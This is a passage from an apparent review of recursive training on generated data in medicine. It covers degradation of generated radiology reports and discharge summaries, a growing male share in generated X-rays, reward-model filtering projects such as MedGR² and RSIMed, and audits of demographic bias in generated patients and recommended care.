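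The much larger Qwen3-8B also deteriorated, but in a different way. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 different words to 37,456 because irrelevant words appeared in the records. Over the same rounds, the terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma, which doctors need when they choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent. The researchers penalized this model for repeating words, which may have led it to use odd ones. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because they also used it in the loop on discharge instructions, where vocabulary shrank.

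The discharge instructions are the more worrying case for practice because the models wrote about particular patients, as real clinical software does. Every model received a real patient's diagnoses and medication lists. Yet when models learned how to respond from generated examples alone, useful advice, such as when to take a drug or come back for a check, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words. By the third round, stock phrases like "it was a pleasure" outnumbered such advice.

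Physicians reached a similar verdict on discharge summaries. Four successive models each wrote summaries for the same 25 patients. Two physicians edited the summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model had written which. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next model, and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

The decline is clear, and most of it occurred between the second and third models. But the model that started the loop already wrote poor summaries. A model is of little use to a hospital if physicians have to change more than half of a summary it writes.

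### False reassurance in X-ray reports

R2GenGPT generates a report from an X-ray image. In this loop, every model was trained on the same real X-rays, paired with reports that the previous model had generated. The share of distinct reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, or about 88 different reports for 9,781 X-rays.

The rate of false reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" on an X-ray that shows serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Over the same rounds, the average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the growing problem was omitted disease.

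The 40.3% rate may understate the danger to sick patients. He et al. describe it as four in ten reports, and they found that 95.2% of the final reports called the X-ray normal. If the rate counts all reports, both figures are consistent with about 42% of the X-rays showing serious disease and nearly all of those patients receiving a reassuring report. A detection rate of 8% also supports this reading.

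Several other figures in this part of the study contradict one another, even in the revised version. Detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30% in one passage and rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another. The fall is more credible because it fits the reported mean of 8% across the five findings. With pneumothorax at 30%, the other four would average 2.5%, which matches the study's description of them as near zero or below 10%. With pneumothorax at 95.2%, the mean would be at least 19%.

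The rising figure probably counts reports that rule pneumothorax out. It equals the share of reports that call the X-ray normal, and a report can't sensibly describe both a normal chest and a collapsed lung. Automatic checks of this kind make mistakes easily. The one behind the detection rates searched for the name of a finding and then for a negation in the 30 characters before it. In a typical sentence like "No pleural effusion, focal consolidation, or pneumothorax", the "No" comes 45 characters before the last word, so the check would record a pneumothorax. Even the 30% may therefore be too high. The figures for effusion also conflict, with detection near zero in one passage and stable in another.

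He and colleagues also combined detection, invented findings and general usefulness into a safety score with equal weights. A figure caption reports that the score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, or 55%, but the main text reports a 70% fall. The 70% figure is inconsistent with the paper's other numbers, because with detection at 8% and invented findings at 20%, the score would be about 0.29 even if usefulness were zero, a fall of only 65%. The starting share of normal reports is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 60% in one place and 40.1% in another.

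The main result holds despite these problems, because the models clearly stopped describing what was in the images. But the rates depend on keyword searches, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

Like Shumailov and colleagues, the researchers generated text with beam search, which favours uniform output. They also required every report to be between 80 and 120 tokens long. They list stable report length among their findings, but these limits nearly guarantee it.

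### A growing male majority in generated X-rays

Image quality declined in every round. The Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, rose from 22.9 in the first round to 115.9 in the fourth. Based on a disease classifier's labels, common conditions such as an enlarged heart kept a fairly stable share of the images, while pneumonia and consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or pus) became rarer.

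The number of images in a category can stay stable while typical examples become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators in a loop on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. X-ray images labelled as showing an enlarged heart may likewise stay common but no longer look like enlarged hearts.

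The clearest sign of bias amplification is the rise in the share of men, from 53.2% in the real X-rays to 69.5% in the fourth round. The odds that an image showed a man doubled from 1.14 (0.532/0.468) to 2.28 (0.695/0.305), growing about 1.19-fold per round on average. This loop had no filter, but a filter that accepted images of women at 84% of the rate for men would produce the same drift. If the drift continued at that pace, men would make up 82% of the images after eight rounds.

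Random sampling cannot explain the change. With 5,534 images per round, it would typically move the share by about 1.3 percentage points over four rounds, but the share moved by 16. Something in the generator or the measurement favoured men.

The measurement may be somewhat unreliable. The study's methods section identifies the classifier used to detect diseases but none used to determine sex or age. A classifier trained on sharp images might label a blurred chest X-ray as male because the outline of the breasts has faded, and part of the trend would then reflect image quality.

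The age results strengthen this doubt. After four rounds on generated images alone, ages had shifted by 10.30 years on the study's measure. With 75% real images in every round, they had shifted by 7.64 years. If each round added an equal shift, the shift with 75% real images should have been about 3.4 years. Much of the measured shift seems to appear as soon as a model generates any image, which could happen if the tool misjudges ages in generated images.

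The generator also took no instructions, so a developer could not request more images of women. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes a generator that accepts a text description and the patient's demographics, so it can produce balanced sets. Requesting equal numbers would balance the counts in each round but would not ensure that the images of women stay realistic.

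Generated images were also weak training material. He et al. trained disease classifiers on either 5,000 generated X-rays or 5,000 real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers trained on generated images scored 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve the scores.

### Real data and more generated data

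He and colleagues compared remedies for text by running smaller loops with GPT-2, most of them using 5,000 radiology reports per round. The next table gives the results after four rounds. The reported multiples imply a starting perplexity of about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 211.5 | 39 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 64 |
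| 25% real | 8.19 | 1.5 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 1.5 |
| 50% real | 6.81 | 1.3 |
| 75% real | 6.21 | 1.1 |

Raising the share of real data from zero to 25% removed most of the rise in perplexity. Raising it further to 75% brought a much smaller improvement.

More generated data did not help. The researchers conclude that it sped up the decline, but the gap in perplexity between 211.5 and 346.6 is weak evidence for that, because the 211.5 figure has a standard deviation of 209.0. Their claim that changing the number of images worsened the skew towards men has even weaker support, because both the growing and the fixed-size image loops in that comparison ended at 74.2% male. Those loops started with about 500 images per round, whereas the main loop, which ended at 69.5% male, started with 5,534.

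Including 25% real reports did not preserve vocabulary, although the study reports that larger shares did better. The loop with no real reports ended with 62 different words, and the loop with 25% ended with 43. The study gives the starting vocabulary as 6,025 words in its text and 3,611 in a figure caption. By either count, both loops lost more than 98% of it.

A model can predict real reports fairly well and still write with a vocabulary of 43 words because perplexity and vocabulary measure different things. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to each word of a real report, including unlikely words, whereas vocabulary depends on what the model writes when a low temperature and a limit of 50 candidates favour likely words. Similarly, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image generator stopped drawing glasses but could still reproduce them from a photograph. Freer sampling might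 recover some of the lost vocabulary.

Another small model fared better with a little real data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination* (2026) repeatedly trained a GPT model of nearly the same size on Wikipedia text. The variety of its output fell almost to zero without real data, but a modest inflow of real data kept the model stable. It made one pass over the data in each round, whereas He and colleagues allowed up to ten. More passes over repetitive text could make a model more repetitive. Radiology reports are also much more alike than encyclopaedia articles.

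Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, also found that the share of generated data was the main driver of collapse. The study's 1,088 GPT-2 runs varied this share and the number of models that produced the generated text. Using several models instead of one seemed to help slightly when there was no real data and made no difference when half the data was real. Buying documentation software from several companies would therefore probably give a hospital little protection on its own.

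Adding real images improved image quality but had an irregular effect on bias. The age shift was slightly larger with 25% real images than with none (10.46 years against 10.30). The share of men was closest to the original, at 52.6%, with 50% real images. A steady 1.19-fold drift would have given about 61% in that loop, so either the drift or the measurement varies a lot between runs. Repeating each loop several times would help show which.

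He and colleagues also warn of false confidence. After four rounds without real data, the model's perplexity on its own output was 1.08, meaning it could predict almost every next word. On real reports it was 211.5. They treat this gap as overconfidence, though perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next word, not how confident it is in a diagnosis. Still, a hospital that tests its model on recent records, many of them generated, could see the score improve while the model gets worse at reading what doctors write.

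The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the study contains two sets of figures. With 25% real data, perplexity on the model's own output is 1.06 in one passage and 1.49 in another, so the gap is either 7.7-fold or 5.5-fold.

### A filter based on resemblance

In their abstract, He and colleagues conclude that mixing real data with "quality-aware filtering" effectively preserves diversity. The text results make this hard to accept. At 25% real data, filtering more than doubled the final vocabulary, from 43 words to 93, but that was still only 1.5% of the original 6,025. The loop with more generated data and no real reports kept 84 words. Perplexity on real reports barely changed, from 8.19 to 8.09. The density of medical terms improved more, from 48.8% to 64.7% of its starting level.

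The filter measures how closely generated reports resemble real ones. It is not a reward model, because nobody trained it on judgements of quality. A larger version of GPT-2 turned each report into an embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers that roughly represents its content. The researchers then measured how far each generated report lay from its ten nearest real reports and kept the closest 75%. But among the real reports, they favoured the half that least resembled the rest.

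Resemblance to real reports is a poor measure of accuracy for rare diseases. A false "no acute findings" passes easily because it looks like thousands of genuine normal reports, but a correct report on an unusual disease may have few real neighbours. If the real data contain only three reports on a condition, at least seven of the ten nearest neighbours must concern something else, however good the generated report is. The acceptance rate for such conditions is therefore likely to be low, and the loss would compound from round to round. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with bags, cite earlier work in which filtering against local reference data disproportionately removed rare kinds of output.

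Choosing unusual real reports works against this loss. Suppose 5% of the real reports concern a rare disease, and all of those fall in the unusual half. Drawing only from that half doubles their share of the real portion to 10%. In the earlier illustration of repeated filtering, that share was about enough to hold the disease at 5% when a quarter of the data was real. The unusual half may also contain garbled or mistaken reports, so a team would want to read some of it first.

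He and colleagues introduced two steps together, discarding bad generated reports and choosing unusual real ones, so the gain from 43 to 93 words could come from either or both. The real reports are at least as likely a cause as the filtering, since they bring back words that the generator no longer produces. A loop that filtered only the generated reports, with a count of how many were kept for each disease, would separate the two effects.

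When 25% of the image data was real, filtering improved the Fréchet Inception Distance by 40%, bringing it close to the result for 50% real data without a filter. But the filter scored images partly on the same features that this distance uses, which accounts for some of the improvement. More encouragingly, the discarded images often lacked anatomical detail, were uniformly grey or showed no disease, which suggests that the filter removed many bland images as well as unusual ones.

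*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a filter that selects for variety instead. When diffusion models were trained repeatedly on generated images, the entropy of the training data fell each round, and the models increasingly copied their training images. Selecting images by entropy improved both quality and diversity. Entropy doesn't measure whether an X-ray is medically correct, so a hospital would also need a check for medical accuracy.

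### How closely the loops resemble a hospital

The main loops discarded all real data after the first model, whereas a hospital archive would keep old records and add new ones. Accumulating data this way keeps average error under control in most experiments, but He and colleagues did not include a loop that did so. Even their mixed loops discarded earlier generated reports and held the total at 5,000.

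A hospital where AI writes a quarter of the reports is closer to the loop with 75% real data, where perplexity rose only from about 5.4 to 6.2 over four rounds. The loops without real data better represent the situation of a team that receives generated notes without the originals.

The findings are also limited by the models used, since the researchers tested the text remedies on no model larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that size alone does not protect a model, but that model started with only 800 real training records. Current systems contain far more medical knowledge before any fine-tuning and might retain rare diseases for longer. Four rounds were enough to ruin the text, but they are too few to tell whether the male share would have levelled off.

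None of the loops included human correction, either. He et al. call for mandatory human checks on generated records, and their physicians corrected discharge summaries. But no model was trained on the corrected summaries, so the effect of the remedy they recommend most strongly remains unmeasured.

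## Medical models trained on selected generated data

Several teams have trained medical models on generated data that they selected in some way, and most report higher accuracy. The training loops that He and colleagues ran had no reward model, so these projects are the main evidence on what a reward model does in medicine. They differ in what generated and selected the data, how many rounds they ran, and which diseases or patients the developers checked afterwards.

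### MedGR²: a learned reward model over three cycles

MedGR² is the project closest to how developers use reward-model filtering on general models. Zhi and colleagues wanted a model that answers questions about medical images. Their generator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions about images, along with reasoned answers. A reward model scored each example, and those above a fixed threshold, whose value the main text doesn't give, entered the training set. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the accepted examples and continued with reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times and generated about 50,000 examples each time.

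The reward model learned to predict four grades:

| Score | Text with this score |
|---|---|
| 10 | A report as the radiologist wrote it |
| 6 | A report with some words replaced by synonyms |
| 0 | A report with phrases deleted at random |
| −6 | An irrelevant or hallucinated answer |

These grades take little work to produce because a program can generate the two in the middle without a doctor. But they mostly teach the model to recognise damaged or off-topic text. Swapping in a synonym lowers the score by four points, even though the meaning can stay the same. None of the grades clearly covers a fluent, complete and on-topic report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side or misses it. Some of the hallucinated answers may contain errors like this, but if they don't, a false "no acute findings" could score well.

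Zhi and colleagues compared training sets of equal size drawn from the same generated pool, either at random or by taking the highest-scoring examples. The high-scoring sets gave clearly better accuracy at every size from 1,000 to 8,000 examples. Training on the top 2,000 examples gave 84.6% accuracy, which was higher than training on 11,000 unselected examples. This is good evidence that a single pass of selection by a learned reward model can improve a medical model, at least on OmniMedVQA, the collection of image questions they used for testing.

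The experiment is much less informative about repeated selection. The examples were teacher-generated, with Gemini as the teacher. Zhi and colleagues describe fine-tuning the generator on high-scoring examples as an optional step, and they report no results for individual cycles. If Gemini stayed the same, a rare finding that the filter rejected in one cycle was just as likely to appear among the candidates in the next. The filter could then reduce the finding's share of the training set, but the reduction would not compound over cycles. Errors in the reward model could still build up because the team retrained it on output from the model being trained, which is the situation Gauthier and colleagues warn about.

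The results vary widely by type of image, which the overall score does not show. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last row, a simple average of the eight types, is not in the paper.

| Type of image | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Selected generated data | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 60.44 | 97.75 | 99.86 | 99.58 |
| MRI | 58.44 | 60.15 | 64.57 | 65.00 |
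| X-ray | 73.99 | 69.37 | 87.52 | 92.65 |
| Ultrasound | 50.46 | 45.11 | 47.14 | 46.47 |
| Skin | 62.48 | 62.11 | 74.34 | 74.55 |
| Retinal photograph | 67.66 | 63.95 | 73.07 | 95.55 |
| Retinal scan (OCT) | 67.40 | 65.66 | 95.62 | 94.42 |
| Microscopy | 61.87 | 60.83 | 71.20 | 67.86 |
| Overall, as reported | 60.29 | 81.32 | 85.59 | 87.45 |
| Simple average | 62.8 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 79.5 |

Accuracy on ultrasound fell by four points, while the overall score rose by 27. Plain fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training answers shows a slightly larger drop, so these results don't show that the filter caused the decline. But the plain fine-tuning figures are also doubtful, because in six of the eight columns, including ultrasound, they are identical to those for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. This looks like a copying error. The same figures appear in the conference version, Zhi, Guo and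 Li (2026).

The overall scores are also hard to compare. The overall score for Med-R1-3B, a rival model, is the simple average of its scores on the eight types, but MedGR²'s reported 87.45% is well above its simple average of 79.5%. By the simple average, MedGR²'s lead over HuatuoGPT-34B, the best of the earlier medical models in the comparison, shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.3. HuatuoGPT-34B also scored 81.7% on ultrasound.

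Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by nearly two points but lowered the score for microscopy, which made up less than 4% of the training data, by more than three. Zhi and colleagues report no results by sex, age, ethnicity or rarity of disease, so it is unclear whether any patient group was similarly affected.

### RSIMed: fresh tasks checked against medical literature

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied rare diseases directly in *RSIMed*. They searched MIMIC-IV, a large public set of American patient records, for hospital admissions whose diagnosis codes matched Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. The model had to name the disease from the record and was tested on 2,452 cases.

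Their main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters. Frozen copies of the original model filled every role except that of the solver, the copy in training:

1. The proposer reads a real training record without its recorded diagnosis, writes ten search queries, and retrieves 16 passages for each from a library of 57 million entries. It uses these passages to write a question and a reference answer.
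2. The validator retrieves three new passages. It rejects the task if the question is incoherent or if the passages directly contradict the answer.
3. The solver answers each accepted task eight times without seeing the passages.
4. The judge scores the answers against the reference, and the solver learns from the scores by reinforcement learning.

The proposer also receives the solver's results on similar earlier questions and aims for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, because the eight scores then differ most.

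RSIMed's judge is an ordinary language model that follows fixed instructions, not a trained reward model. A fifth of the reward is for putting the answer in the required format. The validator does the selection earlier, when it decides which tasks the solver will see.

The validator's rule helps rare diseases in one respect. A reward model can give an answer a low score merely because it is unfamiliar, but the validator rejects an answer only if a passage contradicts it. It keeps tasks with inconclusive evidence, so a disease with almost no literature would have a high acceptance rate, though the validator would also accept wrong answers about it.

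Dai and colleagues audited the result with GPT-5.5-Chat, which looked up fresh references without access to the validator's decisions. Excluding uncertain cases, it rated 84.1% of the accepted generated tasks as valid and about one in six as flawed. It also found that the validator had kept 99.1% of all valid tasks. The audit covered only 147 generated tasks, too few to show whether the flawed ones cluster in particular diseases, and no clinician took part.

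### Why fixed training sets failed

Before fine-tuning, the model named the right disease in 33.4% of the test cases. Fine-tuning on the labelled training cases raised this to 42.1%. Dai and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model further, using reinforcement learning on three kinds of data.

Accuracy rose steadily to 0.516 when the model received fresh tasks throughout training. With a fixed pool of 15,000 tasks from the same proposer, accuracy peaked at 0.441 and fell to 0.359. With only the real labelled cases, it peaked at 0.463 and then fell to 0.133, far below the untrained model's accuracy.

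The run on real cases failed worst, so generated data alone cannot explain the failure. Dai and colleagues think that both fixed sets lacked variety, and that further updates added no knowledge once the solver had learned what the sets contained. That is plausible, but the training settings may also have contributed. The team had too little computing power to tune the settings and used the same ones for every run, so gentler updates might have prevented the fall.

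The solver got worse through repeated updates on the same material, which is also a different failure from model collapse. The training set was fixed, so no rare disease could disappear from it, and no model trained on the output of an earlier one. A developer would see accuracy fall in either case. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have avoided the damage here, whereas a loop that has lost a disease from its data needs new cases of it.

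The successful run also provides little evidence about closed loops, because the proposer never changed and no later model was trained to imitate the solver's text. The library and real records also kept supplying new information. In a random sample of 200 entries from the training pool, 53 were real labelled cases, so roughly a quarter of the pool was real data.

The real cases seem to have mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning on self-generated tasks raised accuracy by 9.5 points after the first fine-tuning stage, but by only 1.6 points (from 0.334 to 0.350) when Dai and colleagues skipped that stage.

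Training on tasks from four stronger models, including GPT-5.5, gave no better results (0.309 to 0.344). The gap between 0.350 and 0.344 is about 15 patients, so it may be due to chance. The clearer finding is that the stronger models wrote tasks that were too easy. The untrained solver got 77% of GPT-5.5's short-answer tasks right in all eight attempts, so it had nothing to learn from those tasks.

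### Which rare diseases improved

RSIMed beat the untrained model in all eight disease groups. The largest gain was in blood and immune disorders, from 0.332 to 0.740. The comparison with real labelled cases is less one-sided:

| Disease group | Test cases | Untrained | Labelled cases, before the fall | RSIMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and other tumours | 695 | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Endocrine and metabolic | 494 | 0.164 | 0.464 | 0.413 |
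| Nervous system | 388 | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.588 |
| Blood and immune | 223 | 0.332 | 0.529 | 0.740 |
| Circulatory | 141 | 0.156 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| Infectious | 102 | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Digestive | 88 | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.364 |
| Other | 321 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 0.249 |

Training on real cases did better on endocrine and metabolic disease, by the equivalent of about 25 patients. Some of that difference could be due to chance. But the smaller, 9-billion-parameter RSIMed model scored 0.518 on the same group, so the larger one had room to improve.

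The final model solved 329 cases that the fine-tuned model had missed, but it failed on 98 that the fine-tuned model had solved, nearly a tenth of that model's successes. Every disease group had a net gain in solved cases, but a group such as tumours contains many diseases, and the 98 failures could include the rarest of them. The final model also got slightly worse outside diagnosis. Its score on HealthBench Professional, a set of consultation, writing and research tasks that physicians wrote, fell from 0.291 to 0.280, while the score of a version without the first fine-tuning stage rose to 0.303.

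Some of the generated tasks drifted from the diagnosis in the patient's record. In a sample of 1,584 tasks, 29% concerned that diagnosis, 25% concerned a related condition, and 37% had no identifiable link to it. The proposer used one record with a diagnosis of epilepsy four times, and each time it wrote about alcohol withdrawal, a common cause of seizures, instead of epilepsy. Its questions became more specific, moving from the first choice of drug to what to do when that drug fails.

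*CasePlay* (2026) describes a way to counter this. Before training, its proposer extracts a list of separate knowledge points from each published case report and removes those that overlap. It then has to write questions about different points, which stops it from returning to the most obvious one.

### Reward models that pick answers and images

UltraMedical trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers from eight models. Zhang and colleagues then had their 8-billion-parameter model answer medical and general questions, and the reward model labelled a better and a worse answer to each. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. They ran only one round because their computing power was limited.

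The average over nine medical tests was only slightly higher, at 77.51% compared with 77.29% using the answers GPT-4 had ranked. Scores in individual subjects changed much more. Anatomy rose from 71.9% to 76.3%, while college medicine fell from 76.3% to 69.9%. The subject tests are short, so chance probably explains part of these changes, but a single round can clearly shift scores in individual subjects while the average barely changes.

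Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of several generated answers to each test question, and compared this with a majority vote. The reward model's picks scored higher than the majority vote for one version of the 8-billion-parameter model (79.52% to 78.40%), but lower for the corresponding 70-billion-parameter version (85.30% to 86.92%). The reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so it may have been too weak to judge the answers of a much larger model.

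When a general-purpose reward model picked among answers from the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model, accuracy on the medical tests was 62.89%, compared with 68.56% for the chat model's single default answer. A hospital that used such a reward model to filter its training data could end up with worse examples than if it had not filtered.

In *RefineNet*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues applied a reward model to real data, so their result shows the effect of selection separately from that of generation. They started with 1.6 million pairs of figures and captions from medical articles. Software had cropped many of the figures badly or matched them with the wrong captions. Gemini 1.5 Flash graded about 11,000 pairs for image quality, text quality and consistency, and a small reward model learned to reproduce a score based mainly on those grades. They then trained an image-and-text model from scratch on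 the highest-scoring pairs.

How strictly they selected made a large difference:

| Training data | Right caption in the top ten | Yes-or-no questions correct | Average classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 44.20 | 62.98 | 83.49 |
| Best three-quarters | 49.75 | 65.14 | 83.39 |
| Best half | 53.35 | 72.59 | 85.59 |
| Best quarter | 38.85 | 63.70 | 82.13 |

The best half of the pairs beat the full set on all three measures. The classification scores are averages over 12 datasets, and the best half improved the scores on nine of them. A random half scored only 35.15 on finding the right caption, so the benefit came from which pairs were kept. The best quarter was worse than the full set on two of the three measures because the loss of material outweighed the gain in quality.

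RefineNet's highest-scoring captions were also very predictable. The top 1,000 had a perplexity of 26.95, compared with 82.24 for the captions ranked highest by a common image-text matching score. Clear writing and typical content both lower perplexity, so we cannot tell from perplexity alone how much each contributed.

One of the paper's examples shows how filtering for quality can remove rare cases. The image's full caption is "and one with polymyositis". Polymyositis is a rare inflammatory muscle disease. Human raters gave the image-caption pair 0.19 out of 1, and RefineNet gave it 0.07. The low score is fair because the caption describes almost nothing, but a filter that drops the pair also drops a picture of a rare disease. A team short of such pictures would do better to rewrite the caption.

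### Models that score each step

Several medical projects use process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue that current models have difficulty locating errors at specific steps. Their *Med-PRM* checks each step against passages retrieved from medical knowledge bases. The score therefore has a source outside the model's own judgement, although there may be few passages on a very rare disease.

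Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MedS³*, trained a small model on its own reasoning. The model explores many continuations of each reasoning step, and each step's value depends on how its continuations turn out. Jiang and colleagues then use the reasoning paths that pass verification to train both the model and a reward model that scores individual steps. The reward model is mainly used later, to choose among several answers to a new question. Its training penalises steps that lower the value of a path, even if the final answer is right. MedS³ beat the previous best medical model by an average of 6.45 points across eleven benchmarks.

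A later comparison was less favourable to MedS³. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, gave several models the same retrieved passages and tested them on four medical benchmarks. MedS³ averaged 69.05%, and the 8-billion-parameter UltraMedical model averaged 72.43%. The test may have put MedS³ at a disadvantage, because it normally relies on its reward model to choose among several answers.

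Finding errors is much easier for a reward model than recognising what doctors prefer. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) reports that its step-scoring model distinguished correct notes from those with errors in 98.8% of cases, but selected the note physicians preferred in only 56.2%. MedGR²'s reward model, which learned partly from deliberately damaged reports, may also be better at finding errors than at recognising doctors' preferences.

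*MAPLE* (2026) uses the reward model during training. The model being trained writes several answers to a question that has no answer key, and a medical reward model scores the steps of their reasoning. A vote that takes these scores into account picks one answer as the label, and reinforcement learning then trains the model towards that label. If most of the answers to an unusual case wrongly name a common disease, and the reward model scores their reasoning highly, training will make the model more likely to give the wrong diagnosis.

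Chen and colleagues found that a quality the reward leaves out can get worse during training. They had a stronger model write transcripts in which it searched the medical literature and answered a question, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the transcripts with a correct answer and adequately supported claims. After this stage, the trained model's accuracy was 69.64%, and 16.5% of its claims had no citation or one that did not support them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose to 74.56%, but its share of unsupported claims nearly doubled, to 31.8%.

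A combined reliability score, which averaged five qualities including factual support, also rose, from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, so it did not reveal the problem either. To fix this, Chen and colleagues gave no credit for a correct answer unless every claim was supported by the source it cited. High scores on other qualities could no longer make up for missing support. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.12%. A developer could treat rare diseases the same way and reject any new model whose accuracy on them has fallen, no matter how much its average accuracy has improved.

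### Nobody has reported the results by patient group

A targeted search for a study that runs a learned reward model over several rounds on clinical data, and reports results by patient group, found none. The main projects each lack at least one part:

| Project | Who wrote the data | What selected it | Rounds | Results broken down by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGR² | Gemini | Learned reward model | 3 | Type of image |
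| RSIMed | A frozen copy of the model | Check against literature | Continuous | Disease group |
| UltraMedical | The model in training | Learned reward model | 1 | Exam subject |
| RefineNet | People | Learned reward model | 1 | Task and dataset |
| MedAgent-R1 | A stronger model | Answer and citation checks | 1 | Benchmark |

Three other studies do report results by patient group, but none uses this kind of selection. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compared the quality of chest X-ray reports by sex, age and race, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that performance was equitable. That conclusion is too strong, because the average score was 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women (higher is better), and a gap of that size can fail to reach significance just because the groups are small. The comparison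 also covers only the finished model, so it cannot show whether training widened or narrowed the gap.

*Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025) had GPT-4o write and revise a definition of the disease over several rounds. The final definition worked best for white men and worst for Black and white women. The researchers think bias in the training and test data is the most likely cause. They broke down results by race and sex only for the final definition, so the disparity could have been there from the start.

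*Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to providing a table of acceptance rates, comparing the training patients before and after filtering and rebalancing. The proportions of men and women hardly changed, but the shares of several racial groups did. The largest change was in the share of patients of unknown race in the data for predicting deaths. These shifts occurred even though the patients were real and no reward model chose them.

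Dai and colleagues could fill part of the gap without training another model. MIMIC-IV records each patient's sex, age and race, and they have saved their model's answers to all 2,452 test cases at 197 points during training. Splitting those answers by patient group would show whether results for any group fell behind as the average rose.

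## Audits of medical reward models and of generated patients

An audit tests one component of a system without retraining anything, so it can provide some of the results by patient group that the medical training projects lack. Both the generator and the reward model in a selection pipeline can introduce a skew between patient groups.

### Who appears in generated records

When a prompt names only a disease, the generator has to fill in the patient's sex and race. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), audited how seven openly available models did this. They combined ten standard prompts with each of 20 diseases and generated 100 records per combination from every model, or 140,000 in total. They compared the generated patients with published figures for real patients in the United States.

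The models exaggerated the sex difference in diseases that mostly affect women. Women make up 75.8% of real patients with multiple sclerosis but 97.3% of those that Qwen-14B generated. For diseases that affect both sexes about equally, the models generated mostly men. Men make up 52.2% of real patients with high blood pressure but 95.7% of those that Llama 2-13B generated.

The errors for race were less consistent. Yi-6B over-represented white patients by an average of 14.4 percentage points, and Yi-34B over-represented Black patients by 14.9. On average, the seven models under-represented Hispanic patients by 11.9 points. The average error for Asian patients was close to zero (−0.8 points), but the standard deviation was 12 points, which suggests large errors in both directions.

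Huang and colleagues call a group under-represented if its generated share is more than 10 points below its real share. This rule cannot detect the loss of a small group, because a group that makes up 6% of real patients could disappear from the generated patients and be only 6 points short. Dividing the generated share by the real share would reveal the loss.

Larger models wrote more complete records but were also more skewed. The share of records that gave both sex and race rose from 63.4% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest. If a developer pooled records from several models and filtered them with a reward model that scores complete records higher, the filter could favour records from the more skewed models.

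These models date from around 2023, and current ones may behave differently. The problem extended beyond small open models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, summarise an audit by Zack and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 failed to reproduce the demographic diversity of medical conditions and wrote stereotyped cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to leave ethnic minorities out of teaching cases.

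Such skews can affect models trained on the records. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites work by Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that image classifiers trained on data with too few patients of one sex performed persistently worse for that sex. Specifying sex and race in the prompt is the simplest remedy, but it fixes only the counts, not what the model writes about each patient.

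### Whether a label changes the recommended care

Researchers test the content by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's group. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used 500 physician-validated emergency cases. GPT-5 received each case once without a label and once with each of 32 sociodemographic labels, and answered questions about urgency, further tests, treatment and mental-health assessment.

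GPT-5 assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalised groups, and overall it did no better than the older GPT-4o. It recommended a mental-health assessment in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. If a developer trained a model on notes containing such recommendations, it could learn this pattern as ordinary care, even if every group had the right number of notes.

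Young and Matthews found much less variation in pain care. Their larger study tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases. The prompts varied the patient's race (four groups) and sex (two), either stating them or implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. However, a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for opioids.

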